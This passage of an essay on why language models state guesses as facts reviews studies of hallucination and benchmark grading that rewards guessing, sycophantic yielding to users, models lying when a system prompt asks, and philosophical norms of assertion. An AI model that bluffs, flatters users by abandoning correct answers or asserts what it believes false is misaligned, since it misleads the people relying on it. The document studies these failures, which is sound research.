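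It also doesn't explain why the model names a single year. If the sixteen candidates include the whole of the 1870s, the model's credence that the station opened in that decade is 0.25 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.70, so it could have asserted the decade without doubting it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that bluffs are often more specific than they need to be, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". Models also guess when nobody insists on an answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

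### Grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace false statements to the first stage of training, when a base model learns to imitate text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, their theorem implies that a well-calibrated base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", so the remaining question is why later training doesn't teach it to do that.

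Kalai and colleagues attribute models' assertion of what they doubt to the way tests are graded. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess made with a credence of 0.25 scores 0.25 points on average, and a guess at any credence above zero scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

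As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still scores 0. A model with a credence of p in its answer then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A guess at 0.25 now scores 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 on average.

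| Threshold | Points lost for an error | Average score at a credence of 0.25 | Average score at a credence of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −6.50 | −1.00 |

The arithmetic is sound, but it only shows what a model would do if its training had made it good at maximizing such scores. Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he wrote with Kalai. He and Kalai did not train a model with these penalties to see whether it stopped guessing.

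The closest experimental support comes from Damani and colleagues, who found that adding a Brier penalty to the training reward made a small model's stated confidence much more accurate. But their reward doesn't teach a model to abstain. A model that honestly states a credence of p receives p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so answering with a credence of 0.25 still earns about 0.06 points. A model trained this way would still guess, but it would state its 25% confidence in the guess.

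Announcing a penalty for errors in the prompt has had little effect on models trained in the usual way. Wang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 points per error, and their models still answered almost every question. This fits the idea that models learn to guess in training. It also means that announcing a penalty in existing benchmarks won't be enough unless developers also train on the new scores.

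### How current models do when errors cost points

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is correct answers minus wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. A model therefore lowers its expected score whenever it asserts an answer with credence below 0.50.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with 79% of its answers correct, which implies that it was wrong on about 12% of the questions and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. It therefore gave wrong answers more often than it held back. About 87% of its definite answers were correct, so most of them were not wild guesses. The wrong answers could be doubtful guesses or confident mistakes.

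Other models guess far less often. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model can therefore have a low rate without knowing much, if it readily declines to answer, and evidently not every language model has to guess.

A newer version of a model can be less cautious than the one before it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the extra wrong answers roughly cancelled the extra right ones.

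On its own test, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, the company briefly changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% after announcing the model, then changed them back. Two Stanford researchers complained to Forlini that OpenAI had given "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of questions. The drop may be real, but we can't tell from it whether Astra knows more or abstains more.

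### Raters prefer confident answers

Preference training is another reason models sound sure. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that raters choose fluent, complete answers over ones that admit uncertainty, and that models learn to sound knowledgeable regardless of what information they have. In one example, a user asks a chatbot for the time in Tokyo, and it answers 3:47 PM. When the user points out that it has no access to live data, it apologizes and agrees that it shouldn't have given a time. DeVilling calls this indifference to truth in Frankfurt's sense, because the training rewards the impression an answer makes and doesn't separately reward accuracy.

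DeVilling offers an argument but no new measurements of what raters prefer. One study the essay cites found that evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to physicians' replies for their quality and empathy, but it did not separately check accuracy. Raters can evidently reward an answer without knowing whether it is true, but that doesn't show they would choose a confident falsehood over an honest hedge. A researcher could test this by showing raters the same answer with and without "I'm not sure, but" and comparing their choices for right and wrong answers. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment is better evidence for the general idea, since the same models made many more unsupported claims after training that rewarded customer satisfaction.

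Preference training does give truth some weight. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it reduced false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can mark down falsehoods they recognize, and many will recognize these, but few will know when a small-town station opened. If this is right, preference training should make models more truthful about familiar matters while encouraging them to make claims about obscure ones without hedging.

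### Models give way to users

The chatbot was right to apologize about Tokyo, but it might have apologized even if its answer had been correct. In *AssertBench*, Lee and Chowdhary (2025) tested how much a user's opinion changes a model's answer. They put each of 2,000 true statements to seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in three separate conversations. The user claimed to know that the statement was correct in the first, claimed to know that it was incorrect in the second, and said they didn't know in the third. The model had to agree or disagree and rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

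OpenAI's o3-mini was the extreme case. Compared with the neutral conversation, its accuracy rose by more than 35% when the user vouched for the statement and fell by nearly 30% when the user denied it. Claude 3.5 Haiku became more accurate whether the user vouched for the statement or denied it.

Most of the models were easier to sway on statements they doubted. In neutral conversations, o3-mini's confidence averaged about 89% on the statements where it later kept to one view and 71% on the others. The gap was small for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (81% and 78%) and reversed for GPT-4o mini. Lee and Chowdhary also found that most models kept to one view more often on statements they had misjudged in the neutral conversation, a pattern the researchers compare to overconfidence among people who know little. But a model that has wrongly called a true statement false may hold that view quite firmly.

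Their calibration results add less than they seem to. Confidence matched accuracy best when the user was right and worst when the user was wrong, with a gap of about 68 percentage points for o3-mini. Since every statement was true, yielding to the user would be enough to produce such a gap. A model that always agreed with the user at 90% confidence would be off by 10 points when the user was right and by 90 when the user was wrong.

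Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, studied longer attempts at persuasion. They asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then sent up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message they asked the question again, but left the repeated question and its answer out of the later conversation so they couldn't influence the next reply. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model had still not been misled after four messages.

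| Model | General facts | Medicine | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

Large models did not always hold firm, as the two Qwen models show. Huang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, but the tested models might have been much less sure. Some may have moved only from slightly above 50% confidence to slightly below it.

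Huang and colleagues expected that asking a model to state its confidence along with each answer would strengthen its resistance, as expressing an attitude can do for people. Resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on hate speech dropped from 61.1% to 4.9%. In other cases resistance rose, by 36 percentage points for Mistral 7B on general facts. Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a number may bring out hidden doubts, or that the extra task may make it harder for the model to keep its answer. A researcher who measures credence by asking for a number in the middle of a conversation can therefore change the model's later answers.

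Neither study tested the newest models, and developers have been working on the problem. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 showed markedly less sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, than Sonnet 4.6.

It is also unclear how often a model that gives way is asserting something it doubts, because a user who claims to know something provides evidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.80 in a statement, and users are five times as likely to deny a false statement as a true one. When the user denies it, the odds should fall from 4:1 to 4:5, which lowers the model's credence to 0.44. Agreeing with the user would then be an honest change of mind. A researcher could distinguish this from deference by presenting the same denial in a note from an equally well-informed stranger instead. A model that follows the evidence should respond equally to both, while one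 that defers to the user should mostly ignore the stranger.

### Instructions and roles

A company that builds a product on a model usually gives it a system prompt, standing instructions that users normally don't see. Developers train models to follow instructions, and sometimes following them requires a false statement. Anthropic found that a system prompt can get Mythos 5.1 to say something it knows is untrue more easily than it can recent Claude models, provided the falsehood seems fairly harmless to Mythos 5.1. This judgement about harm suggests that the model distinguishes true claims from false ones and asserts some of the false ones anyway, much like the models in MASK.

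Assigning a model a role can have a similar effect, even when the prompt doesn't request a falsehood. When Huang and colleagues used a system prompt to assign GPT-4o mini a role with low self-esteem, its resistance to persuasion fell by an average of 19 percentage points. Instructions can also increase resistance. On questions where models had earlier yielded to persuasion, telling them to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments" raised GPT-4o mini's resistance from 60% to 95%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 13% to 39%.

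If a single sentence can prevent so much yielding, GPT-4o mini probably retained the right answers even when it yielded. The evidence is not conclusive, because the sentence also included a warning that the arguments might be misleading. Training for this score alone would be a mistake, since a model that never changed its answer would get 100% but would also ignore good arguments.

Instructions explain why a model makes false statements when someone asks for them or assigns it a role they suit, but not why DeepSeek-V3 made up three birthdays when told to answer only if it knew.

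### Telling the explanations apart

If a model's best answer is improbable, or if its answers are marked only right or wrong, it should state its guesses without hedging and choose the likeliest candidate, whatever the user hopes to hear. If it is rewarded for pleasing people, it should be indifferent to truth and assert the welcome answer whether its credence in it is high or low. Yielding to a user looks like the same indifference if the model's credence doesn't change, but not if the user has changed its mind. Instructions to mislead predict lies, which, unlike indifferent assertions, depend on the model's credences.

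A researcher can distinguish these patterns by changing only the model's credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.25 in 1874 and 0.05 in 1871. The researcher then adds a reliable document to the conversation, which raises the model's credence in 1871 to 0.95.

| What drives the answer | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for correct guesses | 1874 | 1871 |
| A reward for pleasing a user who hopes for 1871 | 1871 | 1871 |
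| An instruction to hide the real date | A year it thinks unlikely, perhaps 1871 | Any year except 1871 |

If a model answers "1871" before the document arrives, that answer alone could be flattery or a lie. Its answer after the document arrives distinguishes the two. Simply instructing the model to say "1871" would not test for lying, because it could obey without taking the real date into account.

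Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tightly controlled such a comparison. They let nine open models reason about a problem, then added one sentence at the end of the reasoning, either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The models then continued and chose whether to answer or call a tool for help. Tool use differed between the two sentences by a median of 20.6 percentage points, and by between 53 and 70 points for two larger models.

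The inserted sentences mostly failed to make the models seek help on the right problems. Only 42% of the changed decisions matched whether the model could solve the problem unaided, typically about 2 points better than changing decisions at random. A model may therefore guess because its reasoning happens to contain a confident phrase, even when it has little chance of being right. None of the explanations based on rewards or users predicts this directly. A researcher running the experiment with the document would need to keep such phrases the same in both versions.

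Changing the prompt can reveal a pattern but not which kind of training produced it. To find out, a researcher could train three copies of one base model on the same questions, one with right-or-wrong marking, one with Kalai and colleagues' penalties, and one with human preferences. If marking is the main cause of flat guesses, the copy trained with penalties should make far fewer low-credence assertions than the copy trained with right-or-wrong marking. If raters are the main cause, the copy trained on preferences should make the most, especially on questions that raters can't check. Comparing released models is a poor substitute because their developers usually combine several kinds of training.

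## Must a speaker believe what it asserts, and do models respect this?

Suppose again that a model gives 1874 a credence of 0.25 as the year the station opened, gives fifteen other years 0.05 each, and tells a user flatly, "The station opened in 1874." Whether this assertion is improper depends on what assertion requires of a speaker. Philosophers call such a requirement a norm of assertion. Most proposed norms rule out the model's guess, but at least one permits it.

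### Knowledge, reasonable belief and belief

Timothy Williamson holds that a speaker should assert only what she knows. One argument for this knowledge norm is that listeners can usually reply to an assertion with "How do you know?" The question presupposes that the speaker knows, so speakers apparently present themselves as knowing what they assert. Another argument uses a sentence similar to Moore's about the rain. If Miriam has one ticket in a fair lottery with 2,000 tickets, it is fine to say, "I think Miriam will lose, but I don't know she'll lose." But it sounds wrong to say, "Miriam will lose, but I don't know she'll lose." The knowledge norm explains why, because the speaker asserts that Miriam will lose and then admits to lacking the knowledge that the assertion requires.

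Under Jennifer Lackey's norm, a speaker may assert something only if it is reasonable for her to believe it and she asserts it at least partly for that reason. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the norm with a glass skywalk. A visitor has seen the inspection results and has crossed safely many times, but she still steps back and expects the glass to give way. Her evidence seems to entitle her to tell a friend that the skywalk is safe, even though she doesn't believe it. The knowledge norm forbids this, since on the usual view knowing something requires believing it. Anyone who thinks the visitor's assertion is proper therefore has a reason to prefer Lackey's norm.

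The simpler belief norm requires speakers to assert only what they believe. Some of the best evidence for it comes from the follow-up questions that Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) discuss in *Assertion is Weak*. Suppose John is bringing takeaway to dinner. Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that it will be Indian, and he says, "He'll bring Indian." A listener can naturally ask "Are you sure?" or "Do you know that?", but "Do you think that?" would be strange, presumably because Liam has already answered it. Liam can also stand by what he said while admitting that he isn't certain, but he could hardly do so while admitting that he doesn't think John will bring Indian.

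### Asserting a best guess

Mandelkern and Dorst agree that speakers should assert only what they believe, but they think belief requires very little confidence. In their view, people can properly assert things they don't know, aren't sure of, and even consider less than 50% likely.

In one of their examples, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery at work, and 1,500 colleagues have bought one each. Lucy asks who is going to win, and Jill says, "It'll be Claire. She bought 500 tickets!" Jill's credence should be one quarter, the same as the model's credence in 1874, but her answer sounds normal. In another example, 98 people have accepted an invitation to a gala. If each has an independent 1% chance of staying away, the chance that all come is 0.99⁹⁸, about 37%. The organizer can still answer "Ninety-eight" when asked how many guests there will be.

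They also cite how people invite and report assertions. "What do you think will happen in the race?" is a natural way to get someone to say "Joe will win", which would be puzzling if assertion required knowledge. When Liam says that John will bring Indian food, a listener can report that Liam thinks so, but not that Liam is certain.

An opponent could reply that these are predictions and guesses, not assertions. Mandelkern and Dorst don't object to the label, but they ask for a way to distinguish predictions and guesses from assertions without simply defining assertions as statements with strict rules. They also reject the suggestion that "Joe will win" is short for "I think Joe will win". Adding "but I don't know" is jarring after "Joe will win" but fine after "I think Joe will win", so the two sentences can't mean the same thing.

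That contrast is also the main evidence for the knowledge norm, so they need another explanation of it. They imagine a quiz contestant who says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started. The host makes her guess, and she says, "The war started in 1760." Both statements are proper, but she can't combine them as "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." Her lack of knowledge can't be what makes the combination improper, since she also lacked it when she guessed, and the guess was proper. It is just as odd to say "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost", and nobody thinks people should assert only what they would bet their lives on.

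Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that speakers must act as if they are certain while making an assertion, but needn't be certain or keep acting that way afterwards. The contestant could give 1760 as the date and then, in a separate sentence, say that this is only her best guess. They admit that they can't explain why people would have such a rule. The rule fits their examples well but does little more than describe them.

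Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, agree that a person only has to think something likely to believe it, but they say that asserting it takes something closer to complete confidence. If they are right, a speaker can believe many things that she isn't entitled to assert without qualification.

### Different verdicts on one guess

The model could instead have said that the station opened in the 1870s, a claim in which its credence is 0.70. The table applies each norm to both statements, assuming that the model's credences fit its evidence.

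| Norm | What the speaker needs | The year, at 0.25 | The decade, at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To know it | Improper | Improper |
| Reasonable belief | Evidence that makes belief reasonable | Improper | Depends on how much evidence belief requires |
| Belief, meaning a credence above one half | To believe it | Improper | Proper |
| Hawthorne and colleagues | Something close to complete confidence | Improper | Improper, though the model may believe it |
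| Mandelkern and Dorst | To believe it, where a best guess counts as belief | Proper if the year is the best answer | Proper if the decade is the best answer |

Mandelkern and Dorst think a good answer balances accuracy against informativeness, so the year is a better answer than the decade only if the extra detail is worth the extra risk. If a wrong answer is worth nothing, the year is better when a correct year is worth more than 0.70 / 0.25 = 2.8 times as much as a correct decade. That might be true for someone filling in a form that requires a year, but someone who only wants to know whether the station is Victorian would do better with the decade.

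The lottery also differs from the station in that Lucy can work out Jill's credence, because Jill mentions the 500 tickets and everyone at work presumably knows roughly how many there are. The model's user, unlike Lucy or a quiz audience, has no such clue. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that standards change with the context, and that a witness under oath should not just say whatever she thinks. A user who asks a reference question probably expects a standard closer to the witness's than to that of office talk about a lottery. Their norm therefore permits an unhedged guess only if both sides understand that a guess is wanted.

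Requiring reasonable belief differs from requiring belief when a model's credence doesn't fit its evidence. Suppose the user pastes in the railway company's own announcement of the opening in 1874, but the model's credence in that year stays at 0.25. Stating the date based on the announcement would satisfy Lackey's norm but not the belief norm. A researcher who measures only credence would count the statement as a low-credence assertion, even though the document supports it.

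All the norms in the table forbid many of the lies in the MASK tests. If a model consistently says in neutral conversations that a proposition is false and then asserts it under pressure, it is not giving its best guess, and its evidence hasn't changed. Even Mandelkern and Dorst's norm, the most permissive of them, forbids this. But complying with a norm is weaker evidence of respecting it than it seems, because a speaker who is indifferent to truth, in Frankfurt's sense, satisfies the belief norm whenever she happens to believe what it suits her to say.

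### Can a language model assert anything?

These norms apply to speakers who make assertions, and some philosophers deny that language models do. *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two requirements for assertion. A speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A base model fails the first requirement because its outputs are only supposed to be likely text. Fine-tuning for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that the fine-tuned model still fails the second requirement.

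Butlin and Viebahn use "sanction" to mean a loss of credibility. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that sanctioning a speaker requires that listeners keep track of its credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is. Preference training arguably makes a model sensitive to their judgements, since raters' views of its answers shape what it later says. But a model would probably have to be conscious or care about something for anything to be bad for it, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for current models.

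They support this last condition with an imaginary thermometer that has a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself, but it is implausible that it asserts anything or that pressing the button sanctions it. The example shows that responding to complaints isn't enough for assertion, but not that the thermometer fails to assert because it has no interests, since it also lacks much else that speakers have, such as the ability to defend, explain or retract a reading.

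Advanced chatbots can do all of those things to an impressive degree, which is part of Williams and Bayne's case for taking chatbot assertion seriously. Williams and Bayne add that chatbots seem to switch between stating facts, asking questions, quoting and telling stories. People worry when a chatbot invents a fact but not when it invents a plot, which makes sense only if some of its outputs present things as facts and others don't.

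Williams and Bayne set out several objections to the view that chatbots make assertions: that a chatbot doesn't understand its words, has no beliefs or intentions, or can't reason about what its listeners think. Tiehen develops the last objection in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*. He argues that reasoning about other minds is a kind of causal reasoning, and that language models can't do it because they can't learn or understand causal relations. He also holds that a speaker must be able to reason about other minds to perform speech acts such as asserting. His conclusion depends on the sweeping claim that models can't learn or understand causal relations.

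As a compromise, some philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy. When a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, she speaks, but he is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne reply that a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's position, because no person chose or approved the sentence it produced. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, agrees that the proxy view leaves nobody responsible. He thinks the chatbot itself is the best candidate for responsibility, so people must either accept that chatbots don't really speak or broaden their notion of responsibility. Another compromise treats talking to a chatbot as make-believe, like a child's game in which a cardboard box is a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that this gives chatbots the same status as calculators.

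Williams and Bayne propose a middle category, proto-assertion, based on how children learn to speak. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo. She may only partly understand the words, has little idea what her listener knows, and doesn't care about her reputation for accuracy. Williams and Bayne think chatbots are also partway to assertion, though with different strengths and weaknesses. They count the result on sanctions as support, because chatbots meet two of the three conditions, and one would expect a speaker that is only partly able to assert to meet some but not all of them.

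This view is more practical than a flat denial because it gives people a reason to correct a chatbot's unsupported statements, as they would a toddler's, without first deciding whether the chatbot deserves blame. The harm to the user is much the same on every view. Someone who prints 1874 in a local history because a chatbot said so has made the same mistake whether the chatbot asserted the date, proto-asserted it or only seemed to assert it.

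### The rules developers set

A developer can set a norm for its model before philosophers agree on whether the model asserts anything. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 revision, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organizes this guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

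An unhedged guess made with a credence of 0.25 breaks OpenAI's rule, even if Mandelkern and Dorst are right that it can be a proper assertion. The philosophers' norms concern the state a speaker must be in to assert something, while OpenAI's rule also covers what the speaker tells the listener about that state. The model could satisfy both by following the quiz contestant's example and saying, "The station opened in 1874. That's my best guess, and I'm only about 25% sure of it."

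*Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, is a document Anthropic uses to train its models. It says Claude should meet "high standards of honesty", and that honesty generally comes before helpfulness when the two conflict. It also warns against being helpful in a "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". Under these rules, helpfulness doesn't excuse a guess that misleads the user, but a model that hedged every date or refused to give any would also fall short. The constitution acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match its ideals.

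Honesty rules also need to allow for fiction and role-play. Claude's constitution uses the term "performative assertions", and Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* applies it to playing devil's advocate or another character. The exception makes sense when the listener knows about the performance, but it is much harder to defend when a company's hidden system prompt gives the model a role and the customer takes the answers as sincere.

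In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new Spec similar in outlook to the old one, but complains that several principles already settle many of its new examples. Such examples give little guidance on hard cases. One of the harder cases for honesty is when a model has 25% confidence in its best guess at a date, because the user may want a specific date and also want to know how far to trust it.

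### Do models recognize Moore's paradox?

Researchers can test whether a model recognizes when someone else breaks a norm of assertion before they test whether it follows the norm itself. Zheng and colleagues did this with Moore's paradox, using eleven open models with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters and Claude Haiku 5.5. They selected 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates written by a language model, and made three sentences from each. The Moorean sentence was "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The coherent sentence ended "but that's okay", and the contradictory one ended "but it isn't". The models read that someone called Robin had sincerely said one of these sentences, and were asked whether what she said made sense.

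Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentence most often, the Moorean sentence less often and the contradiction least often, which is also how people rank such sentences. Haiku did not follow this order when it reasoned before answering. To test whether the models had memorized that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are bad, the researchers reworded the second half or inserted other material before it. No family of models accepted the altered sentences more often than the originals.

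The researchers then kept the words the same but changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says that the side gate is closed, and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The sentence now makes sense because Robin isn't asserting the first half. The table shows how many percentage points the classroom setting added to the models' average acceptance rate.

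| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The Moorean sentence about her worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| The coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The last row is the most useful control. Robin doesn't read "It's my turn" from the worksheet, so she is asserting it, and the sentence should remain odd in the classroom. With reasoning, the models accepted it slightly less often than before, so the classroom setting didn't simply make them more tolerant of strange remarks. Without reasoning, the setting raised acceptance of this control by 10 points, so only about 30 of the 40 points gained by the main sentence seem to come from recognizing that Robin is reading aloud. The coherent sentence is a weaker comparison because the models already accepted it more often, which left less room for an increase.

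### A speaker and a listener in one model

A listener could reach the right verdict on Robin's sentence by working out when a person would say it, or just by remembering a rule about such sentences. To separate these, Zheng and colleagues used a theory called the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener interprets a sentence by reasoning about the speaker's choice of words. They first worked through four situations:

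| Situation | What Robin's evidence shows | What Robin believes | Should the Moorean sentence be possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed: the gate is closed | It is closed | It is closed | No |
| Ignorant: the gate is closed | Nothing | She has no view | No |
| Doubting: the gate is closed | It is closed | A feeling makes her believe it is open | Yes |
| Reading: the gate is open, but her text says "closed" | It is open | It is open | Yes |

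Robin can choose from four sentences: "The gate is closed", "The gate isn't closed", "I don't know whether the gate is closed", and the Moorean sentence.

A literal listener considers only the situations in which a sentence is true. The Moorean sentence is true when the gate is closed and Robin doesn't believe it, so this listener gives the ignorant and doubting situations a probability of one half each. The listener is wrong to include the ignorant situation, in which Robin could not properly say the sentence, and wrong to rule out the reading situation, in which Robin could.

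A speaker then chooses her words with this listener in mind. She prefers sentences that are true in few situations, because they tell the listener more, but she can say only what the norm for her act permits. For a sentence u in a situation s,

S(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) / N(u)

where A(s, u) is 1 if the norm permits the sentence and 0 if it doesn't, and N(u) is the number of situations in which the sentence is literally true. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. When Robin is reading, the norm permits the plain sentence on her page and the Moorean one. The plain sentence is true in three of the four situations and the Moorean one in two, so their weights are 1/3 and 1/2. After scaling, she says the plain sentence with a probability of 0.40 and the Moorean one with a probability of 0.60.

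Finally, a better listener works backwards from that speaker:

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

Here P(s) is how likely the situation was before Robin spoke. If a speaker would never say a sentence in some situation, S(u | s) is 0, and this listener rules the situation out however likely it was.

What the doubting Robin may assert depends on the norm. An evidence norm like Lackey's permits her to say that the gate is closed and add that she doesn't believe it. A belief norm forbids this but permits her to say that the gate is *not* closed, because she believes that, even though her evidence shows the opposite. Both norms forbid the ignorant Robin from saying the Moorean sentence, since she has neither evidence nor belief.

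Zheng and colleagues next asked the models to act as both speaker and listener, using 12 situations built from the models' suggestions about why Robin might have spoken. In one set of prompts, a model rated how likely Robin was to say each of the four sentences in a given situation. In a separate set, it rated how likely each situation was, given what Robin had said.

The speakers that the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models described fitted the belief norm best, whether or not the models reasoned. Nearly all of the speakers would have the doubting Robin say that the gate isn't closed, against her own evidence. When the K2-Horizon models reasoned, they fitted the belief norm and the evidence-based norm equally well.

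The models' judgments as listeners were not consistent with the speakers they had described. Many models described a Robin who would never say the Moorean sentence while doubting, but then named doubt as a likely reason she had said it. Without reasoning, such mismatches affected 2% to 34% of the situations that the speaker had ruled out, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the range was 27% to 58%. A model agreed with its speaker in every situation in only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting. This inconsistency doesn't depend on which norm is correct, because the researchers compared each model only with its own speaker.

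When the models had no context, they rejected the sentence in 70% of their chains of reasoning by naming Moore's paradox or stating that a sincere speaker believes what she asserts. When the context made the sentence acceptable, they mostly reinterpreted it, for example as a report of what Robin's notes said. They never reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was allowed to assert. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, as Zheng and colleagues point out, but here it fits the mismatch between speaker and listener.

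Relying on a remembered rule doesn't by itself set models apart from people, so it doesn't by itself support the objection that models can't assert because they don't reason about other minds. Williams and Bayne note that adults often use cruder shortcuts in conversation. A person who rejects "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is" probably doesn't work through three steps either.

### Knowing the rule and following it

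The study's questions are about Robin, a fictional speaker, so the results don't show that models follow the belief norm when they speak for themselves. Some of the models in MASK broke the norm in a large share of scenarios, and a system prompt can get Mythos 5.1 to break it too. These tests each used different models, so nobody has yet shown that the same model recognizes the norm in Robin's case but breaks it when speaking for itself.

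The descriptions of Robin also state what she believes without giving her a credence, so they can't show whether a model would let her assert something in which her credence is 0.25, which is where Mandelkern and Dorst disagree with everyone else. One of the 12 situations comes close to testing this. Robin thinks it more likely than not that the gate is closed, yet "believes" that it isn't. The smallest Qwen model, with reasoning, gave "The gate isn't closed" 66% of its rating points and "The gate is closed" only 7%. It therefore favored the assertion that matched the word "believes" over the one that matched the odds. This is a single small model, but the result suggests that when models seem to apply a belief norm to Robin, they may be partly responding to the wording of the prompt.

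To test which norm a model itself follows, researchers would need its answers to real questions, with its credences measured in separate conversations, as in the studies of low-credence assertion. The credence at which the model stops hedging would help to distinguish the norms. A model that follows the belief norm should start to state things without hedging somewhere above 0.50, and one that follows Hawthorne and colleagues' stricter norm should do so only near 1.

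Mandelkern and Dorst's norm makes a different prediction, because it depends on the rival answers as well as on the credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.25 that the station opened in 1874, with no other year above 0.05, and a credence of 0.45 that the station was built of brick. 1874 is its best answer about the year, but its best answer to whether the station was built of brick is no. A model that gives its best answers would therefore assert the date at 0.25 but not assert that the station was brick at 0.45, a pattern that no rule setting one minimum credence for every assertion could produce.

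## Does a model have degrees of belief at all, and whose are they?

To find out which norm of assertion a model follows, a researcher has to measure its credences, which assumes that it has some. If a model states the station's opening date without qualification but gives that date a rating of 30%, the rating can reveal doubt only if the model has beliefs. Even then, the rating and the assertion might come from different believers.

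### What researchers mean by a model's credence

Keeling and Street argue that researchers are speaking literally when they make statements such as "the model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*". They also argue that model credences plausibly exist, and that current methods may fail to measure them even if they exist.

Keeling and Street support the literal reading by ruling out two others. They argue that the 75% is not shorthand for a token probability, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, not only in claims about which word comes next. They also argue that it is not just a useful number to extract whether or not the model believes anything, because researchers usually want it in order to make models honest, and some warn against a model that is well calibrated only because it imitates a well-calibrated person. That warning would be pointless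 if the model had no confidence of its own to misreport.

For Keeling and Street, a model has credences only if it has mental states of the same kind that people have, which help to cause its behaviour. This is more demanding than the view economists often take, that a credence is just the number that makes sense of a person's choices. A computer could have such states only if the same mental state can exist in different materials, as functionalist theories of mind allow.

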